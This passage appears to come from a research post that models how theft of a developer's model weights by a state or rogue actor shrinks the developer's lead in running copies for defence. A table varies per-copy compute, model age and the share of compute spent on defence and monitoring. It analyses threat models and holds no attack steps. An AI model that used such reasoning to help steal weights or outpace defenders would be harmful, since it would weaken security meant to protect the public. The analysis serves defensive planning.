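This is a stronger reply than suggesting that one developer could redirect its own chips, but the outside chips help only if they can run a good enough model. Either the developer lets the cloud companies run its best weights, which creates more places where they could be stolen, or the cloud companies use an open-weight model and give up the advantage in quality. There is some precedent for sharing closed models, since Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Nobody seems to have published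 a plan for moving a large amount of compute to defence, so it is hard to say whether the real figure would be closer to 5% or to zero.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the developer's lead over the state changes when one assumption varies and the others stay the same. The last column gives the factor by which theft reduces the lead.

| Assumption changed | Lead before theft | Lead after theft | Effect of theft |
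|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 8.7 | ÷ 10 |
| The best closed model needs four times as much compute per copy as the free one | 22 | 8.7 | ÷ 2.5 |
| The thief needs five times as much compute per copy as the developer for the same model | 440 | 44 | ÷ 10 |
| The developer's newest model is six months ahead of the stolen one | 87 | 58 | ÷ 1.5 |
| The developer uses 4% of all its compute for defence | 7 | 0.7 | ÷ 10 |
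| The developer uses all its compute for defence | 170 | 17 | ÷ 10 |

The share of compute available for defence changes the remaining lead the most. Raising that share from 4% to 100% multiplies the lead by 25, and 4% is the only value in the table that leaves the developer with fewer copies than the thief. That value is plausible, since Dean forecasts that a leading company will spend 4% of its compute on monitoring at the end of 2027.

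A larger model or longer prompts raise the compute needed per copy for both the developer and the rogue actor, so both run fewer copies and the ratio between their numbers of copies stays the same. The ratio changes only if one side runs the model more efficiently. The developer should have that advantage, at least at first.

If the stolen model is larger than the free one, the thief can run fewer copies of it on the same hardware. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run as K2.6. A thief that switched from a free model to one like GPT-5.5 would get copies worth ten times as much but could run only about a quarter as many. On work where more copies can make up for lower quality, the theft would therefore multiply its output by about 2.5, not 10. If the stolen model needed ten times as much compute per copy, the thief would gain nothing on such work.

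How much theft narrows the lead depends on how much better the stolen model is than a free one, how much more it costs to run, and how soon the developer has a better model. The share of compute used for defence and the size of the thief's own stock of chips have no effect, because each changes the lead before and after the theft by the same proportion. Of the changes in the table, the effect of theft falls the most when the stolen model is six months old, from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.5.

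All of this holds for work where several attempts by a worse model can replace one attempt by a better model. But if no free model can carry out an attack, stealing a better model can make the attack possible even with a single server. The number of months until free models catch up then matters more than anything else in the table.
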